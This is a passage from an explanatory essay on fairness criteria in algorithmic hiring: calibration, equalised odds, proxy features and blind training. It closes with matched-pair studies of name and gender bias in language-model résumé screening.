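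The real data covered exam results in Ukraine, pupils in Portugal, borrowers in Taiwan, diabetes patients in Bangladesh and US census records. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a group characteristic, a program searched for a list of people that met all three conditions without lowering the share of correct selections, which the researchers capped at 70%. It found at least one workable list length in 29 of the 32. The failures included a German exam with base rates of 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban pupils. Short lists were easier, which is encouraging for employers because they usually select few applicants. With diabetes rates of 90% among women and 45% among men, only lists covering 5% to 10% of patients worked. Combining characteristics made the task harder. For income, adding sex to race raised the largest gap in base rates from 20 points to 30 and cut the longest workable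 list from 50% of people to 35%.

The program had access to the true outcomes when it built these lists, but an employer doesn't when choosing whom to hire. Bell and colleagues showed that a fair selection usually *exists*, but not how to train a model to find it.

Their three conditions also do not cover rejected applicants. In the table, 37% of rejected applicants from group A are qualified, compared with 19% from group B. By Elzayn and Goldin's equation, the selection has a total disparity of 0.040, higher than the original rule's 0.032. This difference among rejected applicants accounts for 0.034 of it. The tolerances therefore limit disparity less than they appear to, because most of it has moved to the rejected applicants.

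### Redesigning the score or the stakes

Another approach is to require calibration only of the score and equal error rates only of the decisions, as the pool's original rule illustrated. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* gives an exact test of when such a score exists. In each group, the employer's threshold must be no higher than the share of selected applicants who are qualified, and higher than the share of rejected applicants who are qualified. For the pool's rule, any threshold above 20% and up to 63% passes.

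An employer that finds bad hires costly may insist on a 70% chance of success. It would then reject everyone in group B, whose best score is 0.63. Meeting that threshold with equal error rates would require a true positive rate at least 5.4 times the false positive rate. The pool's rule has a ratio of only four (80% against 20%). A sharper assessment that selected 60% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people would meet the requirement, so better data gives the employer more options. In tests on COMPAS, the method removed the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

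The method works by withholding detail. Everyone the rule selects from group A gets a score of 0.80, even if the underlying data would put some at 0.95 and others at 0.60. A vendor could design a score like this for a client who sees only that score. An employer that runs the model itself can see the finer scores and has a financial reason to use them.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, changed something else. The proofs treat base rates as fixed, but people decide whether to acquire a qualification partly according to what they expect to gain. In their model, becoming qualified costs a person $c$, and a favourable decision is worth $r$, which they call the stakes. Qualifying raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so a person does it if

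$$c \le r\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}).$$

This gives equalised odds a purpose beyond fairness between existing applicants, since equal error rates give both groups the same incentive to qualify when the stakes are equal. With the less informative score from the earlier equalised odds example and a threshold of 3 for everyone, being qualified raised a person's chance of selection by 60 percentage points in group A but only 40 in group B. The incentive to train was therefore a third smaller in group B, and this could keep the group's base rate low.

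Penn and Patty first equalise the error rates, then set the stakes for each group so that the same share of each becomes qualified. Predictive parity follows because both the error rates and the base rates are equal. In one of their examples, the cost of qualifying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. People with negative costs qualify even without incentives, and they make up 50% of the first group and 16% of the second. With the pool's error rates, the first group's share rises to 84% if selection is worth 1.67 to its members. For the second group to reach 84%, selection has to be worth twice as much, 3.33.

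Unequal stakes are provably unavoidable when one group's costs are higher throughout the distribution. If the two cost distributions cross, equal stakes can lead the same share of each group to qualify. For example, when the first group's costs are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 2, stakes of 3.33 for everyone lead 84% of each group to qualify. But in another example, the only equal stakes that equalise the two shares are negative, so a favourable decision becomes a penalty and only 16% of each group qualifies.

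In hiring, unequal stakes would mean that two people offered the same job received different pay, bonuses or security because of their group. Few employers would defend that, and the lower-paid group would have an obvious complaint. Timing is also a problem, because Penn and Patty say that the model suits continuing choices, such as paying taxes, and not behaviour that has already occurred. Someone who applies for an engineering job today made the relevant choices years ago, and one employer's offers would hardly have affected them. Paying for training would address the same difference by lowering costs instead of changing stakes. If a subsidy lowered every cost in the second group by 1, the groups would match and equal pay would be enough. Penn and Patty treat costs as harder to change than stakes, which may be true of a tax authority but seems less true of employers, many of whom already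 train people.

### Coins and rooms

None of these methods removes the need to choose a criterion. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that fairness could require only one of eleven proposed statistical criteria, calibration within groups. He uses "unfairness" to mean unfairness to individuals *because of* their group membership.

His argument starts from a principle of logic: if a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. He then describes such a predictor. Everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then sent at random to one of two rooms. The predictor reads the label, gives it as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labelled 0.6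 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of predicted heads that land heads | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |

Every criterion except calibration fails, even though the base rates are equal. The predictor does not use room membership, and no other method could be expected to predict better. The other criteria fail because room A contains clear cases and room B contains borderline ones, the cause that Corbett-Davies and Goel identified. Hedden supports calibration with the usual argument that a score should mean the same thing in every group.

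The coin predictor seems clearly fair, so it refutes the claim that *every* fair prediction needs equal error rates, but it is weaker evidence about hiring. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a hiring score also depends on what the employer measured. A qualified applicant with a low score may well ask for a better assessment, while someone in room B has no grounds to ask for a better label.

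Hedden concedes that his rooms are unlike races or sexes, which are bases of historical oppression and affect the features people have. He replies that a single counterexample is enough to show that a criterion isn't necessary. That is correct, but equal error rates may still be necessary under the conditions that hold in hiring. The example also favors calibration, because its labels are true chances, and any predictor that reports true chances is calibrated for people sorted into rooms at random.

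Calibration has difficulties too, because everyone belongs to several groups at once. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women all score 0.7, and the shares who are qualified are 90%, 50%, 50% and 90%. The score is calibrated for men, for women, for white applicants and for Black applicants, since 70% of each group is qualified. But it is off by 20 percentage points for each of the four combinations of race and sex.

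Calibration can also require a score to use group membership. Hedden imagines people in two rooms holding unlabelled coins, which all have a 10% chance of heads in room A and a 30% chance in room B. The only calibrated score gives everyone the figure for their room, which is the kind of treatment many people call discrimination. If forced to choose, Hedden would give up the requirement that a predictor ignore group membership.

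Hedden's conclusion covers only predictions, not what people do with them. He accepts that an employer or a court might use a fair predictor with different thresholds for different groups, or correct an injustice through a separate policy. He compares this to charging drivers for using busy roads and cutting taxes for low earners, instead of exempting poor drivers from the charge. An employer could therefore agree with him about scores and still equalise true positive rates in its decisions, which are the subject of most complaints about hiring.

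### The balance between errors

Hedden also discusses a criterion from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's 2020 article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. The criterion compares the *ratio* of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. Whoever sets a threshold decides how many mistakes of one kind to accept to avoid the other kind. The rationale is that this balance should be the same for every group, because it would be unfair to give only some groups the benefit of the doubt.

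The COMPAS figures show the appeal of this. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* reports false positive rates of 44.9% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28.0% and 47.7%, respectively. The ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate is therefore 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The mistakes were mostly toward caution for Black defendants and toward leniency for white defendants.

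Equal ratios are easier to achieve than equalised odds when a score is less informative about one group. With the score from 1 to 5 used earlier, a threshold of 3 gives group A a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 20% each. If the employer tosses a coin to choose between thresholds of 2 and 3 for group B, both of that group's rates are 30%, so the ratio is 1 in each group. The employer still makes more mistakes about group B, but it is no more likely to reject a qualified member of that group than to accept an unqualified one.

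The ratio has the same weakness as the error rates it is made from. In the coin example it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the predictor applies the same standard to everyone. According to Hedden, Hellman herself treats unequal ratios as possible evidence of unfairness, not proof, which fits the example. He adds that the strength of this evidence depends on how many clear and borderline cases each group contains, which an employer can estimate only as well as its assessments allow.

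### Hiring after discrimination

Lippert-Rasmussen tests the case for calibration with a hiring example. Of 500 men who apply for a position, 180 are qualified. Of 500 women, only 20 are, because past discrimination kept women from getting the necessary experience. A hiring committee judges everyone by the same standard and correctly classifies 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants of each sex.

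| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, approved | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, approved | 32 | 48 |
| Share of approved who are qualified | 84% | 27% |

A matched-pair test, which changes only the applicant's sex and compares the results, would find no bias. Error rates are equal. Yet the committee's approval means something very different for a man and for a woman, so its judgement is not calibrated in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense. (He applies the word to yes-or-no judgements, where the condition is predictive parity.)

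He argues that three plausible claims can't all be true: that this committee is not unfairly biased, that hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect, and that a lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing. He defends the claim about the committee by supposing that it gave men extra points for being men. Its approval would then differ less in meaning between men and women, but some difference might remain. It is hard to believe that men could still complain of bias against them while enjoying an advantage over equally qualified women.

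He then considers possible differences between hiring and sentencing. If software and the committee reached the same verdict on every applicant, nobody would object to only one of them. It also doesn't seem to matter that a job is a benefit and prison a harm, or that courts belong to the state, since public employers hire people too. He admits that this only puts the burden of proof on people who see a difference. He resolves the conflict by giving up the claim about sentencing, at least where different base rates cause the lack of calibration.

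The job market also shows how a calibrated judgement could be unfair. Suppose the employer uses the figures in the table to correct its judgements. It now accurately treats approval as meaning an 84% chance of being qualified for a man and a 27% chance for a woman, and it hires everyone whose chance is better than even. It hires all 194 approved men and none of the women. The committee had approved 18 of the 20 women who had gained the experience to qualify despite discrimination. Those 18 lose the job because discrimination kept other women from qualifying.

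The employer's concern is also reasonable, since 48 of the 66 approved women would do the job badly. A second assessment, independent of the first and just as accurate, would help more than either policy. If the employer gave it to all 260 approved applicants and hired those who passed, about 98% of the men and 77% of the women hired would be qualified. Everyone would face the same procedure, and the gap between those shares would fall from 56 points to 21.

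Lippert-Rasmussen also argues that one defence of calibration undermines calibration too. The philosopher Robert Long argued that people can't complain about a high false positive rate in their group, because belonging to another group would not have helped them. A Black defendant would have received the same COMPAS score if he had been white with the same record. By the same reasoning, an unqualified man in the job market can't complain about the lack of calibration, since as a woman he would have had the same 10% chance of approval. If the argument works, it shows that neither criterion is necessary for a fair procedure. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts this and treats both kinds of gap as possible signs of bias. He doesn't claim that courts or employers should, all things considered, give up calibration to equalise error rates.

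Both versions of the argument change a person's group and hold everything else fixed. Lippert-Rasmussen acknowledges that this is artificial for race in the United States. If the defendant had been white, he would probably also have had a better education, a better job and a home in an area with less crime, and COMPAS might have scored him differently. He suggests that holding those things fixed is appropriate for judging the procedure alone, but that assessing social justice more widely may require letting them vary.

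## What makes a feature a proxy, and why deleting group labels is not enough

An employer can't make a score blind to race by deleting the race column, because other columns, such as education, work history and address, vary with race too. Researchers call deleting the column "fairness through unawareness". It fails whenever a model can infer the group, even approximately, from the remaining columns.

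Those columns include proxies. People use the word in at least two ways, and a feature can be a proxy in one sense but not in another.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

In the statistical sense, a feature $X$ is a proxy if it helps predict the applicant's group, so that for some value $x$

$$P(A = a \mid X = x) \neq P(A = a).$$

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, call the strength of a feature's link to a protected group its "proxy capacity". Nearly every feature has some. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, uses a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia to show how broad a definition of proxy based on this link is. The allele the test detects is more common in some racial groups, so the result helps predict race. But it would be odd to say that a doctor who uses the test to predict the disease is using a proxy for race.

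In the causal sense, a feature is a proxy if it affects the decision *because of* its link to the group. The model must use the feature, and the feature must be useful because group membership is itself connected with the outcome. Weerts and colleagues attribute a definition like this to Prince and Schwarcz, who write from a legal perspective.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that in the hypothetical pool, 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and that within each group northerners are no more likely to be qualified than southerners. Suppose also that 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in each group hold a certificate.

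| | Group A members who have it | Group B members who have it | Qualified, among people who have it | Qualified, among people who don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern address | 800 | 200 | 46% | 34% |
| Certificate | 500 | 380 | 73% | 14% |

Both features help predict a person's group and whether they are qualified. But once the employer knows the group, the address adds nothing to the prediction of who is qualified, since half of group A's members are qualified in the north and the same share are in the south. The address predicts qualification only because most northerners belong to group A. An employer that selected only northerners would take 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and within each group its selection would be no better than random.

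The certificate is also a statistical proxy, because 57% of its holders are in group A. Selecting by it gives the same results as the pool's original rule, including the impact ratio of 0.76. But within group A, 80% of holders are qualified, compared with only 20% of non-holders. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who pointed out that criteria genuinely relevant to a decision sometimes "also happen to serve as reliable proxies for class membership". So whether a feature is a proxy and whether an employer may use it are separate questions.

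Comparing people within each group is a sensible first check, but it can't show why a feature predicts ratings. If supervisors mark down employees with a noticeable foreign accent, that prejudice will make fluency predict ratings even among immigrants.

### Four hard cases

How strongly a postcode correlates with race depends on who applies. Tschantz imagines a feature that has no correlation with a protected characteristic worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A vendor that tested the feature on applicants from across Georgia would miss the correlation among a client's applicants in Atlanta. On the causal definition, whether a postcode is a proxy depends on why it is useful. If it predicts who will quit because people in some areas have long commutes, race is not the reason, and the employer could record travel time instead. If it still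 predicts quitting among people with the same travel time, the employer needs another explanation before continuing to use it.

A women's college is easy to miss for a different reason: common measures of association average over all applicants, and few applicants attended one. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 women in a pool did, and none of the 1,000 men. Knowing who attended removes only about 1% of the uncertainty about sex across the pool, but all of the uncertainty for those 20 women. Weerts and colleagues found this pattern in census records on 48,842 Americans. A column giving each person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.27 out of 1 as a guide to sex, although virtually all the listed husbands were male and virtually all the listed wives were female.

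In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a test based on a feature's most revealing value instead of its average. The test compares how common that value is inside and outside the group. If the value is 19 times as common inside, a person who has it is 95% likely to belong to a group that makes up half the pool, but only 37% likely to belong to one that makes up 3% of it. A flat 95% cut-off would require a ratio of about 614 for the smaller group, which proxies for small minorities would rarely reach, so Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, fixes the ratio and lets the percentage vary.

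The applicant's college was probably also a causal proxy in Amazon's abandoned recruiting model. The model gave low marks to graduates of women's colleges, more likely because its training data came mostly from men than because of anything about the colleges' teaching.

A career gap is a more mixed case. If more women than men take time out to look after children, the gap is a statistical proxy for sex. It might predict poor performance because skills fade, which would affect men and women alike. It might also predict poor *ratings* because managers doubt the commitment of mothers, and both can be true at one firm.

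Deleting the gap may not help either, for a reason that Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, set out. A year out of work also means a year less experience. If a model gives 3 points for each year of experience, a gap of one year still costs the applicant 3 points after the employer has deleted the gap column. In their linear version, a proxy has no overall effect on the score only if its weight is

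$$\lambda_P = -\lambda_X\,\beta,$$

where $\lambda_X$ is the weight on the other feature and $\beta$ is the proxy's effect on that feature. Here $\lambda_X = 3$ and $\beta = -1$, so the model has to keep the gap as an input and *add* 3 points for each year of it. An employer may well refuse, because the experience really is missing. Whether that loss should count against the applicant is a judgement that no measurement of the gap's link to sex can supply.

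Fluency in the language of the job is the clearest example of a feature whose status as a proxy depends on the job. Someone who answers customers' calls in English needs to be fluent to do the work, even though fluency also predicts national origin. In a warehouse where people seldom need to talk, fluency might predict performance ratings mainly because supervisors get on better with fluent speakers. Fluency could predict national origin equally well in both jobs.

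The causal definition also excludes some features that harm a group. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that uses the vocabulary of an application letter to predict qualifications. They assume, for illustration, that education widens vocabulary and weakens religious belief. The model would then tend to score religious applicants lower. Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination, because vocabulary would get its predictive power from education rather than religion.

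### Many weak cues

So far each feature has stood alone, but a model combines them. Hardt and colleagues use the term "redundant encodings" for ways of predicting a protected characteristic from other features, and a set of features can encode a group that none of its members reveals. If the cues are independent within each group, each one multiplies the odds of membership:

$$\frac{P(A=a \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(A=b \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(A=a)}{P(A=b)} \times \frac{P(x_1 \mid A=a)}{P(x_1 \mid A=b)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(x_n \mid A=a)}{P(x_n \mid A=b)}.$$

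Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B share some small habit, such as listing hobbies. Seeing the habit multiplies the odds that an applicant is in group A by only 1.5. But if the groups are equal in size and the cues are independent, an applicant with eight more cues of this strength pointing to group A than to group B has odds of $1.5^8$, or about 26 to 1, of being in group A. Under the same assumptions, guessing by the majority of cues is right for 60% of applicants with one cue, 83% with 21 and about 98% with 101. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them to reach the same accuracy, but a résumé and cover letter contain hundreds of words, and any of them might be a cue.

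Two features can together reveal a group label that neither reveals alone, so an employer that checks its features one by one can miss a proxy. Weerts and colleagues describe a school that once took only boys and later admitted girls. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age is a strong indicator of a person's sex, but everyone who attended and is over that age is a man.

When the other features encode the group completely, deleting the label changes nothing. Hardt and colleagues note that a lender that ignores race then makes the same decisions as one that uses race to maximise profit. However, a model that could identify the group doesn't necessarily do so. The name on a résumé usually reveals the applicant's sex, but a model that gives the name no weight isn't using it to infer sex.

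### Two scenarios with identical data

Suppose an auditor has the group, score and true outcome of as many applicants as she likes. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that she could not tell apart from these data, although most people would judge them differently. Their examples come mostly from lending and insurance, but the construction applies equally well to hiring. In both situations, group and outcome each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, and each group makes up half the pool.

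In Scenario I, a feature $X_1$ matches the group exactly. It could be the language spoken at home. About 88% of group $+1$ is qualified and 12% of group $-1$, and the home language has no further bearing on performance. A second feature, $X_2$, might be a work-sample test. It equals the outcome plus random noise, so it averages $+1$ for qualified people and $-1$ for unqualified people in both groups. The most accurate score uses both features:

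$$R^* = X_1 + X_2.$$

Everyone in group $+1$ gets a point for speaking the right language at home, and everyone in group $-1$ loses one.

In Scenario II, the score is a single feature that bears directly on the outcome, $R^* = X_3$, such as relevant experience. An applicant with experience $x$ has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2x})$ of being qualified, regardless of group. Members of group $+1$ have more experience on average, but the score does not use group membership itself.

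The data from the two scenarios nevertheless match. In Scenario I, the scores of group $+1$ form two overlapping bell curves, one centred on 2 for the 88% who are qualified and one centred on 0 for the rest. The scores of group $-1$ form curves centred on 0 (12%) and $-2$ (88%). Hardt and colleagues gave experience the same distribution in Scenario II. In Scenario I, as in Scenario II, a person with score $r$ has a chance of $1/(1+e^{-2r})$ of being qualified, in either group. The joint distribution of group, score and outcome is therefore the same in both scenarios, because the distribution of scores in each group and the chance attached to each score are the same.

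Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have a score of 0.5, which gives each a 73% chance of being qualified. In Scenario II they have the same experience, and treating them alike seems plainly fair. In Scenario I, the applicant from group $+1$ got $-0.5$ on the test and the applicant from group $-1$ got 1.5. Their scores are equal because home language also counts toward the score.

Every metric defined so far gives the same result in both scenarios. If the employer selects everyone with a score above zero, it selects 92% of group $+1$ and 8% of group $-1$, with true positive rates of 98% and 50%. A given score means the same chance of success in both groups, but the unequal true positive rates violate equalised odds. The best score that satisfies equalised odds is $R^* - A$ in both scenarios. In Scenario I, subtracting $A$ removes the language bonus and leaves the test result.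 In Scenario II, it takes a point of credit for experience from one group and gives a point to the other, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

Even an auditor who has the features may be unable to tell which explanation is correct, because a file with all three, where $X_3 = X_1 + X_2$, could be consistent with either.

To tell the scenarios apart, she needs to know what causes what and to judge which causes are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues call a feature "resolving" if group membership influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A score shows "unresolved discrimination" if group membership influences it by any route that doesn't pass through a resolving feature. If experience is resolving and home language is not, Scenario I shows unresolved discrimination and Scenario II does not. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, in general, no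 test using only the recorded data can determine whether a score shows unresolved discrimination, even if the score is the best possible predictor.

Their example is a dispute about admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments, and within departments women did slightly better. This clears the university if choice of department is a resolving variable. Someone who thinks schools had steered girls away from certain subjects might reject that assumption, and the admissions figures can't show who is right.

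Weerts and colleagues summarise two criticisms of causal diagrams. The first is that nobody can change a person's race in an experiment, and the second is that a diagram that treats race as a variable that can be switched leaves out what race means socially. Defenders reply that auditors who draw a diagram must at least state which causes they have in mind. Kilbertus and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by analysing changes to proxies, such as names, which an auditor can alter on an application.

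### Equal hiring rates through hair length

A model can also use a proxy in a group's favour. This happens when an employer wants demographic parity but doesn't want to give the model anyone's sex. Some training methods seem to offer both by using sex while fitting the model, to bring selection rates closer together, and then withholding it from the finished model.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, tried one of these methods on 2,000 simulated applicants, about half of them women. The data had two features, years of experience and hair length. Past hiring depended on experience alone, with even odds of a job at about ten years. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so on these figures the firm would have hired about 54% of men and 15% of women. Women also had longer hair, which had never mattered. (The paper's printed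 formulas give the longer hair to the group with more experience, but its text and results have it the other way round.)

Hair length was the only feature with higher values for women than for men, so the model could raise women's hiring rate only by rewarding long hair. Doing so brought their rate to about 1.05 times men's. It also helped long-haired men, including several whose experience alone would not have got them hired. The model put short-haired women at a disadvantage and rejected several with 12 or more years of experience whom the old rule would have hired.

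A parity audit would find nothing wrong. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, reanalysed the simulation by pairing each woman with a man, keeping the total difference within pairs as small as possible. When hiring rates are equal, the number of women who are hired while their counterpart is rejected equals the number who are rejected while their counterpart is hired. But the women who did better than their counterparts tended to have much longer hair than the women who did worse. Black and colleagues add that experience also needs scrutiny, because an employer might not be justified in relying on it if women have less of it due to discrimination.

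The alternative is to use sex openly. Thresholds of about 7 years of experience for women and 13 for men would select a little under 40% of each, without using hair. Every woman with 12 years would keep her job, and men with about 10 to 13 years would lose out. Lipton and colleagues proved that no rule with the same two selection rates can be more accurate than separate thresholds. These select the strongest candidates in each group, whereas a blind model rejects some of them in favour of people who only resemble the group it is meant to help.

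The harm was smaller when they used real applications. They took about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science, which had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, and relabelled a quarter of the admitted women as rejected to imitate past bias. The remaining features predicted sex only slightly better than chance. The blind method rejected 43 applicants whom ordinary training would have admitted, 5 of them women. It raised the impact ratio from 0.71 to 0.78, and thresholds did about as well at the same accuracy. The blind method could not raise the ratio above 0.78, but thresholds raised it to about 1 while losing less than one more point of accuracy.

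Separate thresholds are legally problematic in the United States, where a 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Blind training seems safer because the employer designs one test in advance and applies it to everyone. Lipton and colleagues accept that this fits the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. But they argue that when the other features fully encode sex, a blind model can reproduce any rule that uses sex, so courts should be no less suspicious of the model than of the rule.

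Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, trained neural networks to judge photographs of faces, for example as attractive or not, while selecting men and women at similar rates. The more strictly they enforced parity, the more accurately they could recover a person's sex from the network's internal state, with accuracy reaching 98%. They then imitated these networks by combining an ordinary network with a separate estimate of sex. Switching that estimate to the other sex changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with roughly 7% when they only retrained a network from a new random start. They conclude that methods like these are likely to be unlawful in many US settings, and they want the law changed to permit such methods. A face reveals sex far more clearly than most job applications do, so a hiring model might not depend on sex as heavily.

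Morally, separate thresholds have the advantage of transparency. They keep the order of merit within each sex, and the employer can tell a rejected applicant exactly why he or she was rejected. But a man with 11 years of experience loses to a woman with 8 because he is a man, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that some people will call this discrimination in itself. A blind rule doesn't use sex to judge anyone, and it can be fairer than the hair example suggests if the feature it rewards is connected with the disadvantage. If the model gave credit for years spent caring for children, a man who had spent them that way would benefit for the same reason as a woman, which is not true of a man rewarded for long hair.

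### What removing group information costs

An employer could instead try to clean the data so that no model trained on them can treat the groups differently. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes removing proxies as a popular way to make algorithms fairer. But a feature like the certificate carries information about both the applicant's group and the applicant's ability.

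Smola and Smola proved that if base rates differ, cleaned features carry no information about who is qualified when they have the same distribution in both groups overall, among qualified people, and among unqualified people. For a yes-or-no feature, this is the conflict between demographic parity and equalised odds. Suppose a share $t$ of qualified people and a share $f$ of unqualified people have the feature in both groups. The overall shares then match only when $t$ equals $f$, in which case the feature doesn't help tell who is qualified.

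Partial cleaning has a price too. If the overall shares may differ by $\varepsilon$, and the shares among people with the same outcome by at most $\rho$, then in each group

$$|t - f| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \rho}{|p_A - p_B|}.$$

With $\varepsilon + \rho = 0.04$, the limit is 0.2, a third of the certificate's original 0.6 (80% minus 20%). The employer could reach that limit by ignoring the certificates of a random two-thirds of applicants.

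The theorem applies only when both conditions hold, so an employer can keep useful features by giving one up. The certificate already meets the condition for people with the same outcome. Ranking applicants within their own group meets the overall condition, but it requires the group labels the employer wanted to delete. Smola and Smola also tested three established methods of cleaning features, using income records, COMPAS and Californian census data. Most results fell well short of the limit, so the methods discarded more predictive signal than necessary. Randomised thresholds for each group, like those of Hardt and colleagues, reached the limit.

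The lost signal matters only if the label was worth predicting. In the earlier case of label bias, the groups are equally qualified, but the records understate group B's performance. A feature that reveals membership of group B then improves predictions of the records and worsens predictions of actual performance. Deleting it would appear to reduce accuracy, because the employer can measure accuracy only against the records.

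Sharma suggests adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. A lender could cap the length of an applicant's credit history, so that it no longer singles out older people but still distinguishes a new borrower from an established one. An employer could cap years of experience for the same reason. Sharma's general method uses the other features to calculate a correction for each person, and on synthetic and public data, predictions were better with the adjusted feature than without the feature. But the method works on one feature at a time, so it doesn't protect against weak cues in combination. It also needs a feature that the employer can isolate and adjust, and the cues in a cover letter are spread throughout the wording.

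## Language as a proxy: what the experiments show

Deleting names and pronouns from an application removes the most obvious cues to a person's sex, but men and women also tend to describe themselves in different words. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues measured how this affects text classifiers. They collected 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations and cut the opening sentence of each, which stated the person's job. They then trained three kinds of model to predict the job from the remaining text. For one version of each model, they also deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr".

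Removing names and pronouns hardly changed overall accuracy. For each occupation, the researchers compared true positive rates for women and men, such as the shares of female and male surgeons whom the model correctly classified as surgeons. Women tended to have higher rates than men in mostly female occupations and lower rates in mostly male ones. The correlation between women's advantage and their share of the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86 with names and pronouns, and between 0.71 and 0.74 without them. Removing them also made the gaps smaller but did not eliminate them.

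Such gaps make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose 20% of surgeons are women, and a model recognises 60% of the women and 75% of the men. A recruiter who searches for surgeons with it will get a list that is 17% female. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting names to the curtain that hides musicians at orchestra auditions. Orchestras found that the sound of a candidate's shoes still came through the curtain, so many also put down a carpet or asked candidates to take their shoes off.

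In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) looked for words that reveal gender in 709,000 résumés sent to IT firms. They trained models to predict each applicant's self-reported gender, then deleted the most revealing words step by step. This removed much of the information about gender, but after a certain point a screening model trained on the same résumés began to perform worse. The problem can be harder in other languages. In German, the title of someone's last job often reveals their sex (an engineer is an *Ingenieur* or an *Ingenieurin*). *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines demographic leakage in German résumés written by language models.

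These studies establish that the information is there. To find out whether language models act on it, researchers use matched-pair tests.

### Pairs that differ only in the name

Economists developed matched-pair tests, in which they sent employers fictitious résumés that differed only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied this method to 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except for the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively White in the other.

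Only pairs in which the two profiles get different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 of them and the Black name in 443, a net gap of 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points. A large field experiment with human recruiters had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results could be due to chance given the number of tests. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for differences by sex favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

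A model's decisions can often depend on names even when the net gap between groups is small. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, at 3.0 points, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White name in about 1,460. The researchers had set the models to avoid random variation, so the name changed the decision in these pairs, though most of the differences cancelled out between the groups.

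The result also depends on what the tester asks. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked seven older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, three questions about identical résumés. The models were about 14% more likely to "hire" women than men, and most rated women as better qualified, but five of the seven suggested lower pay for women. An auditor who had asked only about hiring would have reported a bias against men.

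Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap and then separated the name from the wording. They added identity cues to 2,484 anonymous résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role. But the two versions differed in wording as well as in name and pronouns. The male version used words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the female version used words such as "empathetic" and "people manager".

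For 300 of the résumés, the researchers therefore paired some male names with female-coded words and some female names with male-coded words. GPT-3.5 had been retired by then, so they tested four models. With the wording held fixed, a male name, title and pronouns raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three of the four models, by 1.2% to 1.5%, and the senior expert's in only one. With the name held fixed, male-coded words raised both the recruiter's and the expert's estimates in all four models, by 1.0% to 2.9%. A woman who described herself in male-coded words would therefore have closed part of the gap.

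### Dialect

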